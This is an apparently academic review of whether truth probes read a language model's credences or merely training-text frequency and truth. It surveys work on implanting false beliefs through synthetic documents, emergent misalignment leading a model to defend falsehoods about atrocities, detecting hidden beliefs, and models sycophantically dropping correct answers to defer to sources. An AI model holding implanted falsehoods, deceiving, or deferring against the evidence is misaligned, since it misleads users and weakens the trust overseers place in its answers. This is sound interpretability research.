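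A researcher who regards frequency as a confound would plot the sums against the counts, find that they rise by 0.9 for each tenfold increase, and subtract that amount. Both places then score 0.73. But we assumed that the model is surer about Rabat, so the subtraction removed the effect of belief along with the confound. Subtracting only 0.3 per tenfold increase would have left Rabat at 0.93, the score that belief alone would produce.

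Correcting for frequency leaves only the differences in belief that frequency doesn't predict. If the model doubts a claim that appeared thousands of times in its training data, that claim still gets an unusually low score. The corrected score therefore measures how much more or less the model believes a claim than we would expect from the claim's frequency, which may be worth knowing but isn't the model's credence.

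Scores and counts alone can't show how much of the 0.9 comes from belief, which could be all or none of it. The researcher needs some other measure of what the model believes, such as its decisions. Epidemiologists have worked out how to use such a measure. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, describes a variable A that affects an outcome Y both directly and through another variable, Z. To estimate the effect of Z on Y, the analyst must adjust for A, because A influences both. But to estimate the whole effect of A on Y, the analyst must not adjust for Z, because that would block part of the effect. *Not always towards the null* calls the mistake of adjusting for Z in this case overadjustment bias.

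A researcher who wants to estimate how strongly belief affects a probe's score should include both exposure and a measurement of belief in the analysis, but should leave belief out when estimating the total effect of exposure. Subtracting exposure frequency from the score estimates neither effect, because this method doesn't measure belief and instead treats the remaining score as a measurement of it.

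Subtracting frequency affects other targets differently. If people assert true claims more often than false ones, frequency is evidence of truth, so removing it makes a probe for ground truth less accurate on ordinary facts, though it may make the probe more accurate on popular myths. A measure of what people commonly say would lose nearly all of what it is meant to measure.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

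Economists can measure a person's beliefs through bets. For example, they might pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false, where x is the credence that the person announces. This payment uses the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that people maximize their expected payment only by announcing their actual credence. Someone who is 70% sure does best by announcing 0.7. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that this method works on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and alter a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for belief inside the model, and they set out four criteria that an internal representation should meet, each of which is a matter of degree.

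Decoded beliefs should be reasonably accurate on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. If the representation encodes credences, a strictly proper scoring rule can measure their accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein add in a footnote that we might test calibration with claims nobody could know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

**Coherence** means that credences should roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe equally that the dog is to the left of the cup. Checking for coherence can expose some effects of familiarity. For example, a probe that gave higher scores to famous names might give 0.9 to both "Rabat is in Morocco" and "Rabat is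 not in Morocco", so the two credences would add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

Coherence can't single out belief, though, because the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1. Coherent scores can also differ from the model's credences. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues penalizes scores near 0.5 by the square of the smaller score in each pair. If a model had credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in a sentence and its negation, a probe with those scores would incur a penalty of 0.16. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 are just as coherent but incur a penalty of only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme scores, however unsure the model may be.

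Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Otherwise nobody could use it on a subject where the answers are unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single belief-like representation for a probe to read.

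**Use.** The model should use the representation as a belief when it generates text. If a prompt describes rain and offers an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, a model that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true should choose the umbrella. If researchers shift that representation towards falsity and the model switches to the newspaper, that is some evidence that it was using the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that general tests are hard to design, because true beliefs are equally useful to an honest model and a deceptive one, which use them to write different things.

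*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* illustrates the need for this criterion with a forecaster who is paid for accurate stock predictions. The forecaster's only source is an uncle who is nearly always wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite of what he says and does well. The predictions come entirely from the uncle's opinions, but he doesn't believe them and wouldn't buy shares based on them. Similarly, a probe can extract excellent predictions from a model's activations without finding anything the model believes.

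### Accuracy or reasonableness?

Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness, which would require the model's evidence to support the decoded beliefs, whether or not they are true. They grant that this may be more appealing philosophically. Developers choose a model's training text and prompts, so they could deceive it, like Descartes' demon, into terrible beliefs that would still be beliefs. If every passage about Rabat in a corpus placed it in Tunisia, a sensible reader with no other source would believe it was there.

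They still prefer accuracy, partly because reasonableness is much harder to test. A researcher can check "Rabat is in Morocco" in an atlas, but to test whether a belief is reasonable, the researcher has to know what the training text supports. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. The answer can depend on how much of that text was copied, which researchers seldom know.

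Accuracy also better explains why models succeed. Researchers attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain how it writes working code or answers questions correctly. A reasonable but false belief about a programming language doesn't help anyone write a program that runs. If a model represented truth badly and this made no difference to its performance, Herrmann and Levinstein would see no point in calling the representation a belief.

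They make an exception in a footnote for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text, which could form beliefs that are not at all accurate. For these models, reasonableness might be the more worthwhile criterion.

The accuracy requirement resembles the principle of charity, which philosophers use to explain how we could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. Donald Davidson held that we have to start by assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, because otherwise we could never connect the speaker's words to the world. We would begin with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, before turning to harder ones such as monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise require accuracy only on settled questions to which a model should know the answer.

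But they note that David Lewis's version of the principle is closer to the reasonableness criterion they rejected. Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and desires, and to what degree. He would attribute to Karl even "those errors which we think we would have made, or should have made" with Karl's evidence and training. An interpreter following Lewis would therefore expect a language model to believe popular myths if its training text supports them, and to hold beliefs more firmly where the text offers more independent support. On this version, exposure can be a legitimate influence on belief even when it leads the model to believe something false.

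### Does an accuracy standard end up measuring truth?

Suppose that a model's beliefs about 1,000 statements are right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. A probe that reads the beliefs perfectly classifies 90% of the statements correctly. Another probe learns to recognise folklore, where the model is often wrong, from the activations and to report the opposite of what the model believes. If this corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes and introduces no new ones, the second probe scores 96%. A researcher who picks the more accurate probe will therefore pick the one that misreports the model's beliefs on 60 statements, and these are the false beliefs that an auditor would most want to know about.

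The size of a probe's scores can also differ from the model's credences. A probe trained on true and false labels with a proper scoring rule does best when its scores match the proportion of true statements among those with similar activations. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in every statement in two groups, one about famous subjects, where 95% of the statements are true, and one about obscure subjects, where 60% are. If the activations encode which subjects are famous, the ideal probe gives 0.95 to the first group and 0.6 to the second. Because entity popularity predicts truth here, the scores differ between the groups even though the model's credences are the same.

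So an accuracy standard turns a measure of belief into a measure of truth if researchers use it to train a probe or to choose between good probes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose a weaker standard, in which true beliefs are a starting point for establishing a reliable method that researchers can then extend to systematically false beliefs. They also say that accuracy is not enough by itself. In the example, the use criterion would favour the less accurate probe, because its scores match what the model does with the 60 disputed statements.

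Even as a starting point, testing a probe for accuracy favours facts that the training text repeats often, since those are mostly the ones we are confident a model knows. A probe can be accurate on these facts and still fail on obscure claims.

Models with deliberately implanted false beliefs make a good test of whether a probe reports belief or truth, because the two then differ. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 false claims, using 40,000 synthetic documents that supported the claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The model trained on this claim used 450 °F when it wrote code for a smart oven. The models generally stood by their claims when debating another model, and continued to do so when told to answer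 from first principles. Their internal representations of the claims were also often similar to those of genuine knowledge.

A probe that scores the cake claim as true is wrong about the claim but correctly measures the model's credence. Whether the belief is reasonable depends on what the model could infer about the source of the documents. They looked like news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and agreement among thousands of separate writers would be strong evidence. But a single procedure generated them all from a single description, so a reader who knew that would treat them as one source. The model's behaviour suggests that it believed the claim, whether or not the belief was reasonable. Judging the probe by what the model should have believed can therefore also mislead, because the probe would then have to measure the strength of the evidence instead of the model's belief.

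Implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were more fragile, and their representations could be distinguished from those of genuine knowledge. The model trained on the false gravity law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say what a probe should report in this case, because the model doesn't behave as if it had one settled credence.

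Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence that probes trained on ordinary truths can reflect a model's errors. They compared two kinds of further training on Llama 3.3 70B. One taught the model to answer in character as a historical figure. The other trained it to give harmful medical advice, which made it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. On a scale where the average false statement has a probe score of 0 and the average true one has a score of 1, the characters' false beliefs rose by only 0.05, and the models defended them 14% of the time when challenged. In the misaligned model, falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false statements in a wider set.

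The probe scores moved away from the truth along with the models' behaviour, as a measure of credence should. The link was much weaker for individual statements. Among the models trained on characters, the rate at which they defended a claim rose from about 7% when its probe score was one standard deviation below the mean to 27% when it was one standard deviation above.

Checking probes against beliefs instead of facts is also difficult, because someone has to establish the beliefs first. Cooney verified the hidden beliefs of the 13 trained models partly by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. The best detector on these models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was another model that read the same kind of reasoning. Cooney notes that it did best partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning.

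### Do models have credences at all?

If language models have no credences, a credence probe has nothing to measure, and exposure can't affect its score through belief. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to their meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only predicts sequences. On this view, the model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda only in the figurative sense that Wikipedia does.

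*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* argues that a model trained to predict text may still track the truth as a means to that goal. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and they came to track the truth in some matters because it helped them reproduce. Similarly, distinguishing true claims from false ones might help a model predict text. Whether it does is largely an empirical question, because tracking the truth helps only in some environments.

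Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally, as a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, so the claim can be false. Successful truth probes show that activations contain information about truth, but they don't establish that a model has such a state, because they could be reading desires whose strength happens to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might mark a sentence as true without any degree of confidence.

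Keeling and Street also doubt the usual ways of measuring credence from outputs. One way is to ask the model a question, such as whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and treat the probability it assigns to "Yes" as its credence. Suppose the model gives 50% to "Yes", 10% to words with the same meaning such as "sure", 20% to "No" and its equivalents, 12% to "probably", and 8% to irrelevant words. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.5, and adding the synonyms gives 0.6. Dividing 0.6 by the total for all yes and no answers, 0.8, gives 0.75. This still ignores "probably", which surely expresses an attitude to the claim, and it is unclear how to combine a 12% chance of "probably" with a 50% chance of "Yes". Rewording the question can also change all these figures.

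Another method is to ask the model many times and count the answers, but the result depends on temperature, a setting the user chooses. If the model has two possible answers and gives one a 73% chance at the standard temperature of 1, halving the temperature raises this to 88% and doubling it lowers it to 62%. Keeling and Street think the standard setting, which developers use in training, might be a principled choice, but they see no established reason why the proportion of answers should match a credence. Asking the model for its confidence has a similar weakness, because the reply is one random draw from several it might have given. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that the credences models report don't satisfy the basic laws of probability.

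Human beliefs are sometimes incoherent too, so some incoherence doesn't settle whether a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria come in degrees, so a representation can be more or less belief-like. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a stable wrong answer points to a false belief. When the answer changes with the prompt, he compares the model to people who are in between believing and not believing something. A single probe score would be misleadingly exact for such claims.

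Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the question into a test of prediction. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case they asked for three judgments of probability and 13 decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, using this formula for each decision:

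log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of z, with β greater than 0

For a given decision, the constants α and β are the same in every case. If a model acts on a credence, researchers should be able to estimate z from some of its answers and predict the others. For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order when they predicted the decisions from the probability judgments, or the reverse. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often required a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet.

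These results also ease one of Keeling and Street's worries, because a randomly sampled answer can be a good measurement if the samples don't vary much. For the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that models have beliefs. Their z summarises behaviour, while Keeling and Street ask about an internal cause. z can also vary within the same model. When two models reasoned about a case several times before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their answers came from which line of reasoning they happened to write. A probe that reads a bare statement may therefore miss the credence the model would act on after reasoning.

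The cases in these tests were also new to the models, which had to judge them from details in the prompt. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* proposes a similar test for probes. The prompt would say that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, and researchers would check whether the probe assigns a probability of 0.4 to the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. This would show whether a probe can register intermediate credences, without requiring a list of facts. But the credence would come from the prompt, so a probe could pass and still misread beliefs that the model formed from claims that appeared 40 or 20,000 times in training.

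## Do language models treat repetition as a rational agent would?

A rational reader who learns that nine out of ten reports are copies gives those nine almost no weight. If language models discount copies in a similar way, exposure affects their beliefs roughly as evidence should, but if they merely count how often a claim appears, much of the confidence they gain from exposure is unjustified.

Repetition can occur within a prompt or across the training text. A model that reads three reports in one prompt can compare them and see who wrote each. In training, the reports may be many thousands of steps apart, and each one only adjusts the parameters. A model could handle one kind of repetition well and the other badly, so results from prompts don't establish how a model forms beliefs in training.

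### One source in two tables

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, building or event, which differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose one version, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. Because the facts were invented, the models could not use what they had learned in training.

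The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual.

Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues began with a government agency contradicting a social media user and then strengthened the user's side in three ways. The table below compares the average shift, in percentage points, with the shift we would expect from a rational reader in a simple example.

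| Support for the social media version | Average shift, 13 models | Rational reader |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.90 | 17 |
| The same two users heading one table | 6.17 | 17 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.04 | 0 |

In the example, the user's word has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the agency's has a ratio of 3. If the two versions start out equally likely, the odds are 2 to 3 for the user's version, a probability of 40%. A second, independent user doubles the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. The page layout doesn't matter, because two people support the claim either way. If the first user's table is printed again instead, it adds no new source, so the probability stays at 40%.

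The models did nearly the opposite in the last two cases. They hardly responded when the heading named a second user, but responded strongly when the prompt repeated the same table. We could defend part of this pattern, because two names above one table might indicate a joint statement, which is weaker evidence than two separate ones. But two identical tables should also make a reader suspect copying, and neither suspicion explains a shift of 30 points when the prompt names only one user.

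Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B so that its answers to prompts with a repeated table matched the original model's answers without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% (from 45.9 to 9.55 points) when a government agency contradicted an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The improvement carried over to kinds of sources absent from the fine-tuning data. However, the training examples only repeated a table and never added a second source that agreed with the first, so the model was trained to ignore repetition but wasn't trained to value independent support.

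The experiment was limited to models answering without step-by-step reasoning, using neat English tables of equally plausible facts. A model that reasons first might detect that one user appears twice, and real documents differ in wording and plausibility.

### Can models tell copies from confirmations?

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used news reports instead of tables and asked four models whether a single claim was true. The figures below show how often the models accepted 80 false claims about invented people. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as we would expect, since the reports were their only evidence.

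| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies in different newspapers as confirmation, even when told in a note that the copies were reprints of one wire story. But acceptance did not always rise with the number of copies. With ten, it fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. Llama also rejected every claim that came three times from one outlet, whereas the Llama 3.2 model of the same size in Schuster and colleagues' study favoured a claim that one user repeated. The difference may arise because their study had the model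 choose between two rival versions rather than judge one claim by itself.

Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest to the rational pattern. Identical copies made no significant difference to its answers, while differently worded reports did. But it seems to overreact to the note about the copying. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one, and the model accepted 64% of the claims after one report, so the note shouldn't have reduced that to zero. Much of this apparent overreaction comes from having to answer "true" or "false". When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89% of claims with one report and for all claims with the note, which is much more consistent.

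Different wording is also only a rough sign that reports are independent. When a note was added saying that the three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of the claims, and the note had little effect on the other models. Real news seldom comes with such a note. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of articles in a sample of 200,000 had near-copies in another outlet. Their detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but it caught none of the rewrites when three language models each rewrote 200 articles.

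Unreliable sources can influence language models even when the models are told to ignore them. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one. The unreliable source still influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries in one pairing, and none of the tested models kept it out completely.

A model's answer is easier to judge when the correct one is known exactly. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses problems that state how reliable the reports are and how strongly reports from one source depend on each other. Suppose that each report is right 65% of the time and that both possible answers start out equally likely. Three agreeing reports from one source then justify a confidence of 86% if their errors are independent, 74% if the correlation between them is 0.3, 69% if it is 0.6, and only 65% if the reports are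 bound to agree. So counting every report fully and counting each source only once can both be wrong.

Shao and colleagues compared models' answers with and without an instruction to count each source once. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems and became less accurate. Their average squared error rose by 0.044, almost exactly the error that counting each source once produces, so their answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. But counting every report is correct in these problems, so this result doesn't show that the two models would discount copies. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but it did better when they were guaranteed to agree, which suggests it had been counting copies more than once.

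Language models respond to repetition in prompts too differently for a single answer to cover them all. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) embedded repeated statements in a simulated social media feed and found four different patterns in four models. Repetition raised Gemma-3-4b's truth ratings specifically, as in the human illusory truth effect. It raised all of Qwen2.5-7B's ratings, including how interesting a statement was, so the effect was not specific to truth. GPT-5-nano was mildly sceptical of repeated content, and Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements slightly truer but gave them lower scores on some other ratings.

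### Do models follow a source's stated accuracy?

A model that treats claims as evidence should follow accurate sources more often than inaccurate ones. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence in which a source endorsed a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Experts, textbooks and other apparently credible sources also influenced them much more than the user's opinion.

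How much a model should respond to a source depends on the source's accuracy. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 80% to its own answer and spreads the other 20% evenly over the rest. Each other option gets about 2.2%, so the odds of any one of them against the model's answer are 1 to 36. If a source's mistakes are also spread evenly, a source that is right 20% of the time favours the option it names by a factor of 0.2 / (0.8 / 9) = 2.25. The factor is 9 for a source that is right half the time and 81 for one that is right 90% of the time. Multiplying the original odds by these factors gives 1 to 16, 1 to 4 and 2.25 to 1, so only the most accurate source should change the model's answer.

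Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, ran a similar test on four other models and found the same pattern in two of them. At the three levels of source accuracy, Gemma-4-31B switched from a correct answer to the named wrong one 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 stayed between 7% and 10%, which might be reasonable for a model that is very sure of its answers. Qwen3-32B switched 26 to 28% of the time at every level, and deferring that often regardless of the source's accuracy is hard to justify.

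All four models also followed "a subject expert" more often than "most people" (41.1% versus 12.5% overall). Goldman's argument that a small reliable group can outweigh a large unreliable one supports that ordering, at least for difficult exam questions. The result is also evidence that these models don't simply side with the larger group.

A model that responds to credibility can still be poor at distinguishing between sources, though. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted suggestions from the user and from a credible source, where some suggestions were right and others wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the source 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. The two models differed much more in how readily they changed an answer than in how they distinguished between the user and the source. Instructions that made models less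 deferential to users also made them less responsive to credible sources.

Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' theorem as a standard for judging such changes and don't claim that models calculate with it. Older models failed to meet this standard in more basic ways. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 passages that supported the right answers to science questions, and its average stated confidence was 0.943. When they added sentences contradicting half of each passage, its confidence was 0.945, whereas a rational reader would have become less confident.

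### What training does with contradictory answers

A model learns facts more reliably when they occur more often in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found this relationship across languages from an early stage of training. But claims that appear often also tend to be true and well supported, so this result can't show whether a model responds to the evidence for a claim or only to how often the claim appears.

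Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) removed the difference in frequency by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one version of the training text, and in another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem.

Comparing the correct solution with a single error can overstate a model's preference for being correct. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half evenly among ten possible errors. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any particular error, even though the model is no more likely to be right than wrong. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all possible errors combined. On this measure, a model that just reproduces the frequencies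 in its training text scores 50%.

When errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. The figure would have been 77.6% if the correct solution had been compared only with the error that occurred in the text. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution on this text, although the measure is biased against them because they spread some probability over strings they have never seen. Even with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one received 36.1%, more than the 20% its frequency alone would give it.

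This resembles the argument about the height of the Great Pyramid, where correct figures agree and mistakes scatter. Here, correct solutions agree across different problems, because a model that learns to calculate can predict all of them but no random error. In a further experiment with larger models, Krestnikov made the errors more predictable by letting one visible digit determine which entry of a fixed table produced the error. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 43.4%, down from 54.9% with random errors. Krestnikov could not tell whether the model had moved towards the false system or just become less sure of the correct answer.

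The consistent false rule still received about half of the probability. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 48.8%, or 49.3% when the competing solutions were equally long, and models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results. The one exception was a different false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a derivation. The correct solution received 55.6% against that rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

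The model's training text contained two orderly systems in equal amounts and gave no sign of which was correct. We would expect a reasonable reader with no other information to split evenly between them, so it would be too harsh to call the model irrational for not rejecting the consistent false rule. When the false rule was more frequent, the model favored it. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

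A single program produced all those extra false solutions by applying one rule, so together they deserve only the weight of one source, like the matching verdicts in Barnett's chicken example. But a model trained to predict text is right to expect the more common solution more often, whether or not it is true. Krestnikov measured these predictions, which may differ from the model's credences, and he makes no claims about commercial models.

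### Disputed medical claims in real training text

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) studied 12 disputed or debunked medical claims in three open training corpora, Dolma, C4 and RedPajama. They used GPT-4o to classify samples of documents as supporting or opposing each claim, and estimated totals from the samples. Dolma contains about 46,000 documents that support a link between vaccines and autism, but only about 330 that recommend magnet therapy for arthritis. If only the number of supporting documents mattered, models should have been far more inclined to repeat the vaccine claim.

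The balance of opinion, by contrast, favors magnet therapy. Among the Dolma documents that took a side, 31% supported the vaccine claim and 66% supported magnet therapy. By the same estimates, about 102,000 documents opposed the vaccine claim and 170 opposed magnet therapy. If each denial cancels one assertion, the vaccine claim has about 56,000 net denials and magnet therapy has 160 net assertions.

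Jia and colleagues found that misleading answers from OLMo and Alpaca correlated more strongly with the proportion of documents supporting a claim than with the number of supporting documents. None of the three instruction-tuned models with open training text denied the claims about magnet therapy or about fluoride causing cancer, which had the highest proportions of support.

So the models' answers did not depend only on how often a claim was asserted, but each document may still have had equal weight, whatever its source. The documents supporting disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and rarely from peer-reviewed research. A careful reader would give little weight to a shop's claims about the magnets it sells, but the study doesn't test whether the models did so. Jia and colleagues also found many duplicated pages and suggest that counting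 only unique documents might predict the answers better. If it did, that would be some evidence that copies carry less weight in training.

A model's answer also depends on how the question is framed. When Jia and colleagues asked four general models whether there was any evidence for a claim, 10% of the answers supported it, compared with 31% when they asked how the supposed effect worked, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" The correlations are suggestive at best because they come from only 12 claims and fairly small, older models.

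### Does training teach models whom to trust?

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggested that models learn to recognise groups of truthful and untruthful authors, which might let them weigh sources without anyone labelling them. Writers who are right about vaccines, for example, may also tend to be right about the climate and share a formal style. A model that learned these connections could infer an author's group from a few sentences and predict the rest of the text accordingly.

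In one experiment, a small model was trained on equations by invented authors, who used either the true or the false meaning of each operator. When some authors were reliable across all operators, the model predicted that a new reliable author would use the true meaning of an operator it had never seen that author use. This pattern disappeared when each author was reliable on a different set of operators. But a special token identified the author of every equation, whereas real text often doesn't identify its author.

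Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. By their own ratings, the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 32% to 58%. This fits their proposal, but they acknowledge that "no" is often the right answer in this set of questions, and a model could learn that without learning anything about truthful authors.

Learning who is truthful would help a model only if it also absorbed more from reliable authors. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on definitions that stated who each alias stood for. Definitions that began with one random string always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and those that began with another string never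 did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, each beginning with one of the two strings, without any questions that could confirm them. Afterwards, the model's answers agreed more often with the new definitions that began with the reliable string.

This is the clearest evidence that ordinary training can make a model give more weight to a source with a good record. The effect was small, appeared only in models with about a billion parameters or more, and depended on word order. The researchers also could not explain why definitions with a completely new string did better than those with the reliable one on a test that asked directly for the person behind an alias.

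Slocum and colleagues found little sign of such trust in a later experiment with realistic documents. They rewrote the synthetic documents they had used to implant false claims. Some versions cited well-known, credible people and institutions, some cited believable fictional ones, and others removed every affiliation. These changes made little difference to how strongly the model adopted the claims, though replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat.

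These results needn't conflict. The training text had repeatedly confirmed one random string and contradicted the other, whereas a famous name in a synthetic document may tell a model little about whether that document is reliable. The number of apparently separate documents may also have hidden any effect of credibility. Better tests would vary the credibility of a few documents, or compare many copies of one article with the same number of independent articles. An earlier study by Churina and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on increasing proportions of false claims and changed many of their answers, but Metales and colleagues note that it did not compare copies with independent articles.

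## What do existing truth probes respond to?

Training on a claim changes a model's answers about it, but a truth probe's score depends on the model's activations, which don't necessarily change in the same way. We can also interpret most probe results in two ways, depending on whether we compare the probe's score with the facts or with the model's credence.

### Errors the model makes by remembering

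A language model makes some factual errors because it has learned nothing about a subject, and others because it has learned something misleading. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang and colleagues tested whether probes can detect both kinds. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and checked the answers against the Wikidata database.

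Geva and colleagues had earlier found three steps in how a model gets such a sentence right. Early layers gather the model's stored information about the subject at the position of the subject's name. In the middle layers, attention (the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text) carries this information to the last word. The upper layers then pick out the attribute that completes the sentence.

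Cheang and colleagues interrupted the second step. They blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares two probability distributions, P and Q, with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 60% to 10%. The divergence is then 0.21 if we count all other answers as one. A drop from 12% to 10% would give less than 0.001.

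An error counted as associated if blocking the name changed the probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The paper's example of an associated error is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago." He was born in Honolulu, but text about him mentions Chicago so often that a model may answer from that connection. The paper's example of an unassociated error is a hypothetical model guessing "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person it has no information about. The paper also says Obama studied in Chicago, as an example of the same connection producing a correct answer, but he taught law there and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

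Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error. They report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen error. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two errors score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore doesn't establish that a score of 0.8 means a credence of 0.8.

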